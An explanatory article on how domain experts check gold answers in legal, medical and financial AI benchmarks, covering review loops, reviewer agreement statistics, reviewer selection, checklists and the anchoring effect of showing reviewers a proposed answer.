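# Expert Checking of Gold Answers in Legal, Medical and Financial AI Benchmarks

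## Gold answers, expert reviewers and the rejection loop

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. In law, medicine and finance, the questions resemble professional work, such as deciding whether a contract binds a minor, how long a patient should stay on preventive treatment, or what a company earned once an analyst adjusts its accounts. A program, a person or a second model compares each response with the gold answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, and the results add up to a score. Benchmark builders often state that specialists have verified the gold answers, which can mean anything from one lawyer reading them through to a second analyst redoing all the calculations. If the specialists miss a wrong gold answer, correct responses to that question count as errors.

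### One item from author to release

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) collects 928 financial-research questions from 52 specialists, most of them current or former investment bankers and private equity investors. One question concerns Dayforce, whose management publishes an adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and tax, with certain costs left out). Dayforce records part of its spending on software development as an asset, so that spending would reduce profit only gradually, through amortisation, but the adjusted figure leaves out that amortisation too. The task is to work out whether last year's adjusted figure was too high, too low or about right for an investor who regards the spending as a real cost, and by how much. The gold answer is that it was too high by $90.1 million, so management's $410.5 million becomes $320.4 million.

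An item consists of the question, any source material, the gold answer and the scoring instructions. This one also has 30 rubric criteria worth 91 points in total. Each criterion is a statement, worth a set number of points, that a response either meets or does not meet. For example, a response earns 4 points for identifying the $410.5 million, and 1 or 2 points for each amount that helps explain the difference between that figure and the $104.1 million of EBIT under standard accounting rules: $156.6 million of stock-based pay, $120.0 million of amortisation and $29.8 million of other items. The $104.1 million and these three amounts add up to $410.5 million, which a reviewer can check in a minute.

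The author is the person or model that wrote the item and its first gold answer. BigFinanceBench required authors to test each question on AI systems before submitting it, and a question qualified only if the project's own research agent and at least one other leading system got it wrong. When two capable systems disagree with the author, either the question is hard or the author's answer is wrong, so someone else has to check the answer.

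That is the job of the reviewer, a domain specialist other than the author who accepts, returns or discards the item. In BigFinanceBench, the reviewer redid the author's calculation, then checked, among other things, that each rubric criterion covered a single idea and had a sensible rounding tolerance. The reviewer sent comments to the author, who edited and resubmitted the item, and they repeated this cycle, called the rejection loop, until they agreed. On an item like the Dayforce one, comments could range from noting a missing tolerance to disputing whether to subtract the year's development spending or its amortisation. Of the 928 accepted items, 748 (81%) have substantive reviewer comments or edits, and Wang and colleagues think the true share is higher because their log keeps only the final state of each comment thread. They have released 50 items and withheld the rest to keep them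 out of the training data for new models.

Legal projects use similar loops. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a specialist in the relevant area of law edits each question, returns it to a legal assistant for changes, or archives it. The specialist and the assistant then decide as a committee on any questions that remain. When reviewers cannot agree, a project may add adjudication, in which another expert or a panel decides. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a financial search benchmark, a second expert solves every question from scratch, and the team resolves any difference from the original answer by the strongest available evidence, not by majority vote.

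### What makes an answer correct

How fully a reviewer can confirm a gold answer depends on what makes it correct. Anyone who has the company's filing and accepts the question's premise can check the Dayforce answer by redoing the subtraction, so one careful reviewer is enough. Even here, professional opinion plays some part. Wang and colleagues told authors to give a step its own criterion only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in a perfect answer. Wang and colleagues did not test this rule of thumb.

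Legal answers usually rest on an outside authority, such as a statute, that applies only in one place and for a limited time. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, it may need the consent of the minor's legal representative, before or after the purchase. The item therefore has no single gold answer unless it names a jurisdiction.

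A gold answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. In *AusClinBench*, a set of 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, Epstein (2026) asked for the minimum period of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The gold answer, 10 years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review. The Australian guideline had changed in 2020 to 5 years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the 2017 rule and were marked right. Epstein, a general practitioner who wrote all the gold answers and had no independent reviewer, later corrected the item. A reviewer can settle answers of this kind if the item states the place and date and the reviewer checks the current text instead of working from memory, though the approval holds only until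 the rule changes.

Medicine also has many questions that no document or rule decides. At the 2025 St. Gallen breast cancer conference, a panel of 70 specialists voted on treatments for which the evidence was thin or conflicting. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared four models with the panel's most popular option on 81 of these questions, each with between 61 and 69 votes. "Correct" here means the judgement that most competent specialists would give, so an extra reviewer can add a vote but cannot confirm the answer. The models picked the panel's first choice 54% to 64% of the time. Oseledchyk, an oncologist, reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two models matched the panel, and judged that the models had made a defensible alternative choice in 14 of them and in another 8 had favoured options that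 fitted the evidence and that the panel had underweighted. This is one oncologist's reading, but it is enough to cast doubt on scoring such questions as simply right or wrong.

Medical educators dealt with disagreement among experts long before language models. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build tests that mark students on how closely their judgements match those of an expert panel. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes 750 questions of this kind. The model reads a case, receives a new piece of information and rates on a five-point scale how far it changes the likelihood of, say, a diagnosis. A reasonable answer that differs from the experts' still earns partial credit. This reflects expert opinion more accurately than a single gold answer when specialists are split, as physicians often are in HealthBench, OpenAI's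 health benchmark.

Review organizers should have authors record which kind of support each gold answer has. Otherwise, a reviewer may approve a matter of opinion as if it were a figure in a filing.

### Where an error can sit

A benchmark item can be flawed even when its gold answer is correct, because the question, the stated reasoning or the scoring rule may be at fault. For *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark on companies and markets, the reviewer separately judged whether the question was clear, the gold answer was correct, the evidence supported it, and the company and date matched. The reviewer accepted 400 of 403 candidates.

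The Dayforce item has a small fault in its question. Wang and colleagues barred relative dates such as "the latest quarter" because the right answer would change within months, yet this question asks about "last year". In the rubric, "last year" means the fiscal year that ended in December 2024, which is a safe reading in 2025 but a doubtful one in 2026. Other questions have no answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found one that applied a sodium correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The rheumatic fever item, by contrast, had a clear question and a wrong gold answer.

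Some gold answers come with stated reasoning, a worked explanation that can be wrong even when the answer is right. Reviewers for *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of 10,198 finance examination questions, therefore checked the explanation as well as the question, the answer options and the gold answer. *R2MED* (2025), a benchmark of medical document search, kept items with imperfect reasoning as long as the documents listed as relevant really were relevant. That is reasonable when the score depends only on which documents a model finds. It would be a poor policy for BigFinanceBench, where the reasoning steps are rubric criteria and a bad step loses points.

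Scoring rules can be wrong even when everything else is right. *Recursa* (2026) lists 46 faulty rubric criteria in 30 tasks about a firm's deal documents. One task is to find a document showing which costs the parties had agreed to add back to a company's earnings. The criterion accepted only an internal memo, so a response that cited the signed credit agreement, which lists the same add-backs, would have failed. Other criteria let wrong responses pass. In AusClinBench, exact matching rejected "the entire limb" because the gold answer was stored as "entire_limb". After Epstein gave nine such items a fixed list of options, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, though part of that rise may be because choosing from a list is easier.

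A few such faults can change a decision. Epstein proposes that regulators allow a clinical product to use any model that meets a set standard on local rules. The best model in AusClinBench got 127 of 137 questions right, but the result was undecided because its margin of uncertainty straddled Epstein's pass mark of 95%. If two of the gold answers to those 127 questions had been wrong, the model would have clearly failed. Law firms and investors who pick tools by benchmark score run the same risk, with clients or savings at stake. As Ye and colleagues point out, developers also reward models for matching gold answers during training, and when a gold answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

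### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Accounts of expert review often include a figure for how well the reviewers agreed. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers gave the same verdict. It flatters reviewers who pass nearly everything, because they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

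Observed agreement is how often the two raters agree. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance if each kept their own pass rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the other's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

Suppose that reviewers A and B each pass 94 of 100 items:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
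| A passes | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| A fails | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would fail it with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so expected agreement is 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. If each reviewer had passed only half of the items, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is low here because, of the 11 items that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 1.

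Real reviews can look worse. In *BanTMedQA*, a benchmark built from Bangladeshi patients' questions, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had two doctors rate each of 2,000 answers written by a third. Both passed 1,804 answers, both failed 4, and they split on 192. Raw agreement was 90.4%, expected agreement 90.5% and kappa −0.011. Ahmed and colleagues regard kappa as uninformative when one verdict is so common, so they also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes far less chance agreement in such cases and was 0.894. They are right that a kappa near zero does not show that the answers are bad. But if the doctors had failed answers at random, at the same rates, they would both have failed about 5 of the same answers, and they actually both failed 4. One doctor's fail therefore did not help predict the other's, which a reader who saw only the AC1 would miss. Ahmed and colleagues report the counts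 for all four combinations of verdicts, which readers need to judge a review. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, shows the same pattern, with a kappa of −0.11 on one quality rating despite exact agreement of 78.6%.

Neither measure shows whether the reviewers were right. Two doctors who had learned the 2017 rheumatic fever rule would both have approved Epstein's outdated gold answer. Some kappas also measure agreement about responses rather than about gold answers. The two AI models that grade responses for BigFinanceBench reach kappas of 0.95 to 0.97 on whether a final answer is correct, but they are given the gold answer and could agree just as closely if it were wrong.

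## Choosing reviewers and deciding what they must check

Readers can judge an expert review only if the benchmark's builders report who did it and what they checked, and many builders do not. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria, including whether experts had reviewed the data and whether anyone had validated the reference answers. They found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 of the 56 (55%). A language model proposed each score, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected it. The scores were based only on public papers, code and websites, so the 55% is the share of benchmarks without a clearly documented audit or review. Some of the 31 may have had a careful review that nobody wrote up, and even a well-documented review can be poor.

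### Who counts as an expert

Benchmark builders use the word "expert" for people with very different training. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) is a Korean benchmark of 1,414 true-or-false items on court work, such as summarising judgments and finding precedents. Three attorneys certified by the Korean Bar Association reviewed every item, and a former judge checked that the instructions resembled real judicial practice. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong court cases and describes a review in which "multiple legal experts" examined each annotation. It also states that all the annotators were undergraduates majoring in law.

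Students may have been good enough for that job. The gold answer in each Hong Kong case is the court's own ruling, so much of the work was checking that GPT-4 had extracted the claims, facts and reasoning correctly and that the facts did not reveal the outcome. A careful student can do that by comparing the item with the judgment. The Korean attorneys had a harder task because they also had to notice when an item left out a fact, provision or precedent that could change its answer. A reviewer's own training matters more when less of the work can be done by comparing the item with a document.

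Reviewers need reference material even when they have relevant credentials. *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) contains 4,235 questions from graduate finance textbooks. People with finance degrees who answered questions from the benchmark without reference material matched the gold answers 79.8% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the gold answers, but most are probably human mistakes, so a reviewer working from memory would reject many good items.

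The type of credential should also suit the questions. A chartered financial analyst has passed examinations on a broad syllabus, which is good preparation for reviewing textbook questions. Recent work with company accounts is probably better preparation for the Dayforce question, which is about whether management's adjusted earnings are too high.

### Matching and screening reviewers

*Thomson* (2026) describes a language model built at Thomson Reuters mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. In an appendix on working with domain experts, Chen, Parker and colleagues recommend matching people to a sub-specialty, because an experienced cardiologist may not be proficient in oncology, and tax and securities are similarly separate. They also advise planning for the scarcity of specialists in any one area before fixing a project's scope.

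Few projects can afford a specialist for every topic. The three TriBench-Ko attorneys covered ten areas of law, from constitutional law to social security, so they probably worked on some items outside their main practice. A cheaper arrangement is for generalists to review every item and pass doubtful ones to a specialist. A generalist may not know enough to recognize a doubtful item, so the specialist should also check a random sample of the items the generalist accepted.

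Matching reviewers to questions by place matters as much. A California lawyer is not qualified to approve the German answer to the question about a 16-year-old's online membership. Where national medical guidelines differ, a doctor who trained abroad may confidently approve the wrong country's rule.

A screening test shows whether a candidate reviewer can find errors. The organizer gives the candidate a mix of correct items and items with planted errors, then measures the detection rate (the share of wrong gold answers the candidate rejects) and the false rejection rate (the share of right gold answers the candidate rejects). Both rates are necessary because a candidate who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

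The planted errors should be ones that a hurried professional could miss. TriBench-Ko's false statements, written to test models, are good examples to follow. They include invented case numbers in the Supreme Court's real format, summaries that leave out an essential part of the judgment, and provisions that do not apply to the facts.

A short test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a candidate will catch. A candidate who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an observed detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The test can screen out someone who catches 5, but it cannot reliably rank a candidate who catches 14 below one who catches 17.

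### A checklist for each part of the item

The instruction "Check that the answer is correct" is too vague, because a reviewer can follow it by redoing the last step and trusting everything before it. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 300 tasks in which an AI agent searches Chinese legal and company records. Its guidelines go further, requiring annotators to run the searches themselves and produce the answer independently.

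One task gives a company's registration code and asks for the total amount involved in cases where courts restricted the company's spending. The annotator has to find the company's name from the code, retrieve its four cases, and add 686,550, 385,353, 17,875 and 2,456,446 yuan to get 3,546,224. A reviewer who only repeated the addition would confirm the total even if the code belonged to another company or the search had missed a fifth case.

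Li and colleagues also required that any legal provision be accurate, current and relevant to the task. GPT-4 had reworded the questions to sound more natural, so annotators had to confirm that the new wording still led to the same answer. When in doubt, they had to consult official texts and were encouraged to ask legal experts.

The table below extends this approach to all three fields.

| Part of the item | Every field | Law | Medicine | Finance |
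|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does it contain what is needed to reach one answer? | Which country or state, and on what date? | Are the patient details that affect the answer all there? | Which reporting period? The whole company or one segment? |
| Answer | Does the reviewer get the same answer from the source? | Does an exception or a later ruling change it? | Are the units stated and correct? | Are the currency, scale and rounding correct? |
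| Reasoning | Does each step follow from the last? | Does it deal with every condition in the rule? | Does it fit this patient's findings? | Do the figures share a period and an accounting basis? |
| Source | Does the cited passage exist and support the answer? | Was the provision in force on that date? | Is this the current guideline for that country? | Has the company since restated the figures? |

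A legal gold answer can state the right rule but cite the wrong source. Article 1082 of China's Civil Code bars a husband from filing for divorce while his wife is pregnant or within a year after she gives birth. Until the Code took effect in 2021, the same rule was in Article 34 of the Marriage Law, which the Code repealed. A gold answer that cites Article 34 for a divorce filed today would therefore reach the right result under the wrong law. A reviewer who knows the rule well could easily miss the error, so whether the cited provision is in force needs to be a separate item in the review.

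Legal reasoning can also go wrong by applying the wrong standard. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a passenger sued Hong Kong's railway operator after slipping in a station. Their system first applied strict liability, which can make an operator liable even if it was not careless. The ordinance requires only reasonable care, and under that standard the claim failed.

In medicine, a missing unit can reverse the meaning of a number. A blood sugar of 20 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre and dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre. Missing patient details are harder to notice because an experienced doctor tends to fill them in without thinking. If the right dose depends on kidney function and the item doesn't give it, the reviewer should return the question, even if the gold answer would suit a typical patient. Reviewers should also record which edition of a guideline supports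 the answer, which would have made the outdated rheumatic fever item much easier to catch. Formal coding systems for diagnoses and clinical terms can help clarify what a term means, but Chen, Yu and colleagues found that half of the 56 benchmarks they examined did not align with any formal medical standard.

In finance, mistakes about the period are common. Walmart's fiscal 2025, for example, ended in January 2025, so most of it fell in calendar 2024. Question writers can also easily confuse company and segment figures, such as Amazon's overall operating margin and that of its cloud division.

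Rounding figures before a calculation can greatly distort the answer. If revenue rises from $1.449 billion to $1.551 billion, growth is 7.0%, but an author who first rounds the figures to $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion gets 14.3%. The tolerance for rounding also affects scores. On XFinBench's text-only calculation questions, OpenAI's o1 model scored 34.2% when its answers had to match exactly and 62.0% when Zhang and colleagues allowed a small error. The human score rose from 63.8% to 77.6%. The reviewer should therefore approve a stated tolerance along with the number.

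For a gold answer, a yes or no on each line of the checklist, with a reason for every no, is more useful than an average rating. XFinBench had three evaluators rate each item from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and 98.0% of items averaged at least 4 for the correctness of the answer. Some of those answers could still be wrong, because the evaluators judged correctness against the textbook's own answer and could pass an error in it. Seeing that answer may also have made them readier to agree. An average of 4 can also hide a mistake that one evaluator found, if that evaluator gives the item 2 and the other two give it 5.

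### Why checking the answer does not check the reasoning

A reviewer who checks only the final decision can pass faulty reasoning, because different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, especially when only two answers are possible. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on decisions under written rules, covering policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. In its opening example, two responses both correctly reject a claim. One overlooks a valid waiver of the deadline and rejects the claim as late. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it falls outside the coverage.

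To measure how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues scored the decision and its justification separately. The benchmark's reference answers determined whether each decision was right. Three senior legal professionals then independently judged whether the response had stated complete and consistent grounds for it, with the required grounds in front of them. They reviewed 720 model responses:

| | Complete grounds | Incomplete grounds | Total |
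|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 340 | 236 | 576 |
| Wrong decision | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 340 | 380 | 720 |

Of the 576 right decisions, 236 (41%) had incomplete grounds. The second row has a zero because, by definition, a response with a wrong decision cannot count as complete.

The 41% includes right decisions that a lawyer would not call badly reasoned. Zhao and colleagues count a justification as incomplete if it omits any required condition, even when another condition already settles the matter, and their prompts did not always ask models to cover every condition. They also balanced the sample across models and tasks, so the figure does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Because the sample contained only model responses, it is weak evidence about explanations that experts write themselves. The result is still a serious warning for projects in which a model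 drafts the gold answer and its explanation, because a reviewer who confirms the answer may assume that the explanation is sound too.

Writing down the required grounds seems to help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues' automatic checker, which compares a response with those grounds, agreed with the lawyers on 627 of the 720 responses (87%, kappa 0.74). Agreement was much higher on contracts (176 of 180) than on basketball transactions (143 of 180). They also tested 18 existing AI evaluators that did not have the required grounds. When two responses both reached the right decision but only one gave complete grounds, the best evaluator scored that response higher only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger models may do better, but for now an author should list the grounds an answer needs before a person or a machine reviews the explanation.

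Zhao and colleagues also let reviewers report a problem with the reference material, a feature worth copying. If any of the three reviewers did so, or if no two gave the same verdict, the response stayed unlabelled. This happened with 104 responses, and a new independent review found no fault in the reference material for any of them. Without this option, a reviewer who suspects the gold answer is wrong must either accept it or fail a response that may be right.

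### Testing the guideline before the review begins

Reviewers work from a written guideline, which can have flaws just as the items can. Chen, Parker and colleagues cite a study by Ruan and colleagues, which found that 77% of the human evaluation guidelines it examined from major language-processing conferences had at least one of eight kinds of flaw: ethical oversights, unconscious bias, ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, unaddressed edge cases, assumptions about what the annotator already knows, inflexible instructions, and "other". For example, an instruction to reject outdated answers is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the answer must be current on the date in the question or on the date of the review.

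Chen, Parker and colleagues recommend finding such flaws before spending much expert time. Their workflow, put in terms of a benchmark review, runs as follows:

1. A language model drafts the guideline from a description of the task, the possible verdicts and the known edge cases.
2. A person revises the draft against the eight kinds of flaw. Some of them, such as unconscious bias, need human judgement.
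3. A language model, prompted with a few examples, looks for flaws that remain.
4. Several experts independently judge the same calibration batch, which the organizer has chosen for variety and difficult cases. They then discuss their differences, and the organizer updates the guideline.
5. The full review begins. The organizer measures agreement and sends back only the disputed items, and a neutral expert named in advance decides any deadlock.

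The order within the fourth step matters because if the experts talk first, they may all adopt the most senior person's reading, and then no disagreement will appear to expose an unclear rule. The choice of batch matters too, because experts will agree on easy items even under a bad guideline.

Chen, Parker and colleagues say that skipping calibration is the most common cause of low agreement. They base this on experience and do not report a comparison of projects with and without calibration. Calibration can also teach reviewers to make the same mistake, so the batch should include some items whose answers the organizer has already established from the source.

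*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, puts training before the pilot. Trainers explain the guideline clause by clause, with correct and incorrect examples where available. Annotators then read it themselves and confirm that they have understood it. In the pilot, several annotators independently label the same documents, and the team revises the guideline, repeatedly if necessary, until disagreement falls to "an acceptable range". The team should define that range before the pilot, or it will be tempted to accept whatever level it reaches. The pilot is not meant to produce usable data, which is sensible because the rules are still changing.

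Reviewers can also look for gaps in the labelling instructions. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a process in which online workers first search for examples that the instructions leave unclear. The person running the project then decides how to label some of these examples and adds them to the instructions before labelling begins. Specialists should be even better at this search than crowd workers. For example, a tax lawyer asked for three cases that the guideline cannot settle might start with a statutory amendment that has been enacted but has not yet taken effect.

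Some gaps in the guideline will appear only during the full review, so the organizer should number each version and record which one reviewers used for each item. If a later version changes a rule, the organizer can then find the items that reviewers accepted under the old rule and send them back for another check.

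## Answering blind or checking a proposed answer

The guideline also has to specify whether reviewers see the gold answer before they work out their own. In a blind review, the reviewer answers the question without seeing the gold answer, and someone then compares the two. In a shown-answer review, the reviewer reads the gold answer and judges whether it is right. Blind review is slower because the reviewer has to repeat the author's work, but seeing the gold answer first tends to bias the reviewer towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

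On the Dayforce question, a reviewer who sees the $90.1 million answer and the figures used to calculate it can confirm the arithmetic without considering whether the author subtracted the right amount. A reviewer answering blind has to decide whether to subtract the year's development spending or its amortisation, and the answer depends on that choice.

### What a blind mismatch can mean

When a blind reviewer's answer differs from the gold answer, the gold answer may be wrong, the reviewer may be wrong, or the question may allow both answers. If 50 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong and the reviewer answers 90% of questions correctly, the reviewer will disagree with about 95 of the 950 correct gold answers and nearly all of the 50 wrong ones. About two-thirds of the mismatches are then the reviewer's mistakes, so always adopting the reviewer's answer would add more errors than it removed.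 Someone therefore has to check both answers against the source for each mismatch, as the FinFIRST team did.

Blind review fails when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the question writer, such as relying on the outdated rheumatic fever rule, because their answers match and nobody looks further. Reviewing a proposed answer has the same weakness. It is also worse at exposing ambiguous questions, because a reviewer who sees one acceptable answer has little reason to look for another.

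### FinQA's blind check

An early example of blind checking is *FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a set of 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about the earnings reports of large American companies. The researchers hired two more professionals to answer a random sample of 200, giving the steps of each calculation in a form that a program could run. The results matched the gold answers 92.25% of the time for one professional and 90.06% for the other, an average "execution accuracy" of about 91%. The two professionals matched each other 92.65% of the time.

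The 9% of answers that did not match is not the error rate of the gold answers, and Chen, Chen and colleagues do not break the mismatches down by cause. They present the 91% both as evidence that the gold answers are good and as the human performance that models should be compared with. These uses conflict, because the second counts every mismatch as the professional's mistake.

The two professionals' mismatches with the gold answers add up to 17.7% of the questions, but they disagreed with each other on only about 7.4%, so many of their mismatches must have been on the same questions. If all the percentages cover the same set of questions, the two agreed with each other but not with the gold answer on roughly 3% to 5% of them. Those 5 to 10 questions are the most likely to have a wrong gold answer or ambiguous wording. The estimate is rough because some questions seem to have been left out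 of the calculation. Any percentage of 200 questions should be a multiple of 0.5, and none of the published figures is.

A match also doesn't prove that the gold answer is right. One question asks how the number of shares vested at Garmin changed from 2005 to 2006, "considering the weighted average fair value of options". The gold calculation divides the total value of the shares that vested each year by the average value of the options granted that year. But options usually vest over several years, so many that vested in 2006 probably dated from earlier years, when options were worth far less ($9.48 each in 2005, against $20.01 in 2006). The method is doubtful, but the question's wording leads a professional to use it, so a blind check would probably produce a match.

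The check was also expensive for its size. Each blind answer cost $2, about as much as writing a question, so getting one for every item would have roughly doubled the cost. Cheaper reviewers would not have helped, because crowd workers matched the gold answers only 51% of the time, which would have left about half of the questions to investigate.

### How a shown answer influences the reviewer

People who check existing answers agree with each other far more than people who start from scratch. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) asked crowd workers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. Workers could accept, change or remove each link. When three workers checked the same link, two or more declined to accept it in under 5% of cases. In an earlier project where people made such links from scratch, agreement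 was 16% among three annotators and 26% between two.

That gap overstates the effect of showing an answer. The earlier project used a different dataset, and the original annotators and two AI systems had all produced the links that three workers checked, so those links were probably easy. Ding and colleagues relate the difference to the default effect, the tendency to accept whatever option is already there. Their workers often approved the AI systems' links at a higher rate than the gold ones, which suggests that approval meant a link was good enough more than that it was the one correct answer.

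A cleaner experiment, by Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, used five trained students and 360 sentences. The task was to mark the grammatical role of each word and the word it depends on. For every sentence, one student reviewed another student's analysis, and two others each reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that does the same job. This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against each of them:

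| What the reviewer corrected | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| The Turbo parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| The RBG parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored about the same on the gold standard that people had written, but each won clearly on the standard that began as its own output. Where the standards differed, a fifth student who did not know their origins preferred the human-written version in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. A benchmark whose gold answers began as one model's drafts may therefore favour that model, even after careful review.

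The effort required to reject an answer also affects how people check it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a proposed value, presented as an AI's, and asked whether the value was correct. Some workers, chosen at random, also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. This extra work led them to reject fewer values, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no clear difference after adjusting for the workers' characteristics.

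The type of error made a much bigger difference. Workers caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors recognisable only by applying the task's written rules. Mistakes about legal exceptions and accounting definitions are probably closer to that last group. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference.

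### Evidence from specialists

None of these experiments tested lawyers, doctors or financial analysts. Specialists know more and have more at stake, so they might be less swayed by a wrong answer, though doctors, at least, are still sometimes swayed.

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. According to Healio (2022), 149 doctors made 5,322 interpretations of biopsies from 90 patients. They first worked without an earlier diagnosis, and more than a year later received the same images with another specialist's diagnosis attached. Their own diagnoses shifted towards the one they saw, in some cases from right to wrong. *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports similar results among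 doctors who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Benchmark organizers should not rely on reviewers who say that they can ignore a shown answer.

In breast screening the effect looks smaller. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women in England whose mammograms were each examined by two readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screen, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no problem, hiding the decision made almost no difference. Disagreements went to arbitration, so a doubtful case missed that further review if the second reader followed the first. The study was observational, and other differences between screening centres may explain part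 of the gap.

Specialists can also abandon a correct answer they have already given. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgement. Experts relied on the AI more under time pressure and less if they had more professional experience.

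Copying figures from clinical trial reports is closer to the work of checking a financial benchmark. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues on 30 trials. When two people extracted the data independently, the error rate was 21.7 percentage points lower than when one extracted the data and another verified it. The independent method took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled medical results barely changed, but averaging protects a benchmark less, because a correct model loses a point for each wrong gold answer.

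There seems to be no comparable experiment with lawyers or financial analysts. The evidence closest to legal work comes from *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms examiners. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the review was blind.

Some evidence suggests that showing annotators a proposed answer need not bias them and can make them more accurate. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites three studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators. In the paper's own experiment, students sorted tweets by attitude to pandemic measures. Those who saw suggestions from a model trained on expert labels were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw none.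 But 97% of the suggestions on the test tweets were correct, so a student who accepted every one would have done better still. Suggestions help when nearly all of them are right, but a review cannot assume that they are, because its purpose is to find the wrong ones.

### Workable compromises

The most useful compromise is to have reviewers answer first and compare their answers with the proposed ones afterwards. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used this design to look for wrong labels in four datasets that record whether a short text is consistent with a source. Two of the paper's authors independently judged 222 examples without seeing the original labels or the ones language models had proposed. They agreed on 168. After they discussed the other 54, they agreed on 207 in total, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85.

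Discussion nearly always raises agreement, so the direction of the changes is more reassuring than the higher kappa. In 69% of the changes, an expert who had passed a text accepted that it contained an inconsistency, usually one that the other expert had spotted. Such flaws are easy to miss. In one example, a boy had driven a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends, and the text said that he was driving a taxi. The two experts saw only examples on which the models disputed the original label, so any labeling error that the models also made would have gone uncorrected.

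In a benchmark review, the reviewer should record an answer and its source before seeing the gold answer, and the system should keep that first answer. The reviewer then decides whether the gold answer is right, their own is right, or both are defensible. Reviewers who abandon their first answer should explain why, since experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned correct ones. Before reading a rubric's criteria, the reviewer can list the points a good response needs.

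If having experts answer every item blind would cost too much, the organizer can limit blind answering to a random sample and to items that require judgement or a long calculation. In an audit of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, physicians recomputed answers blind.

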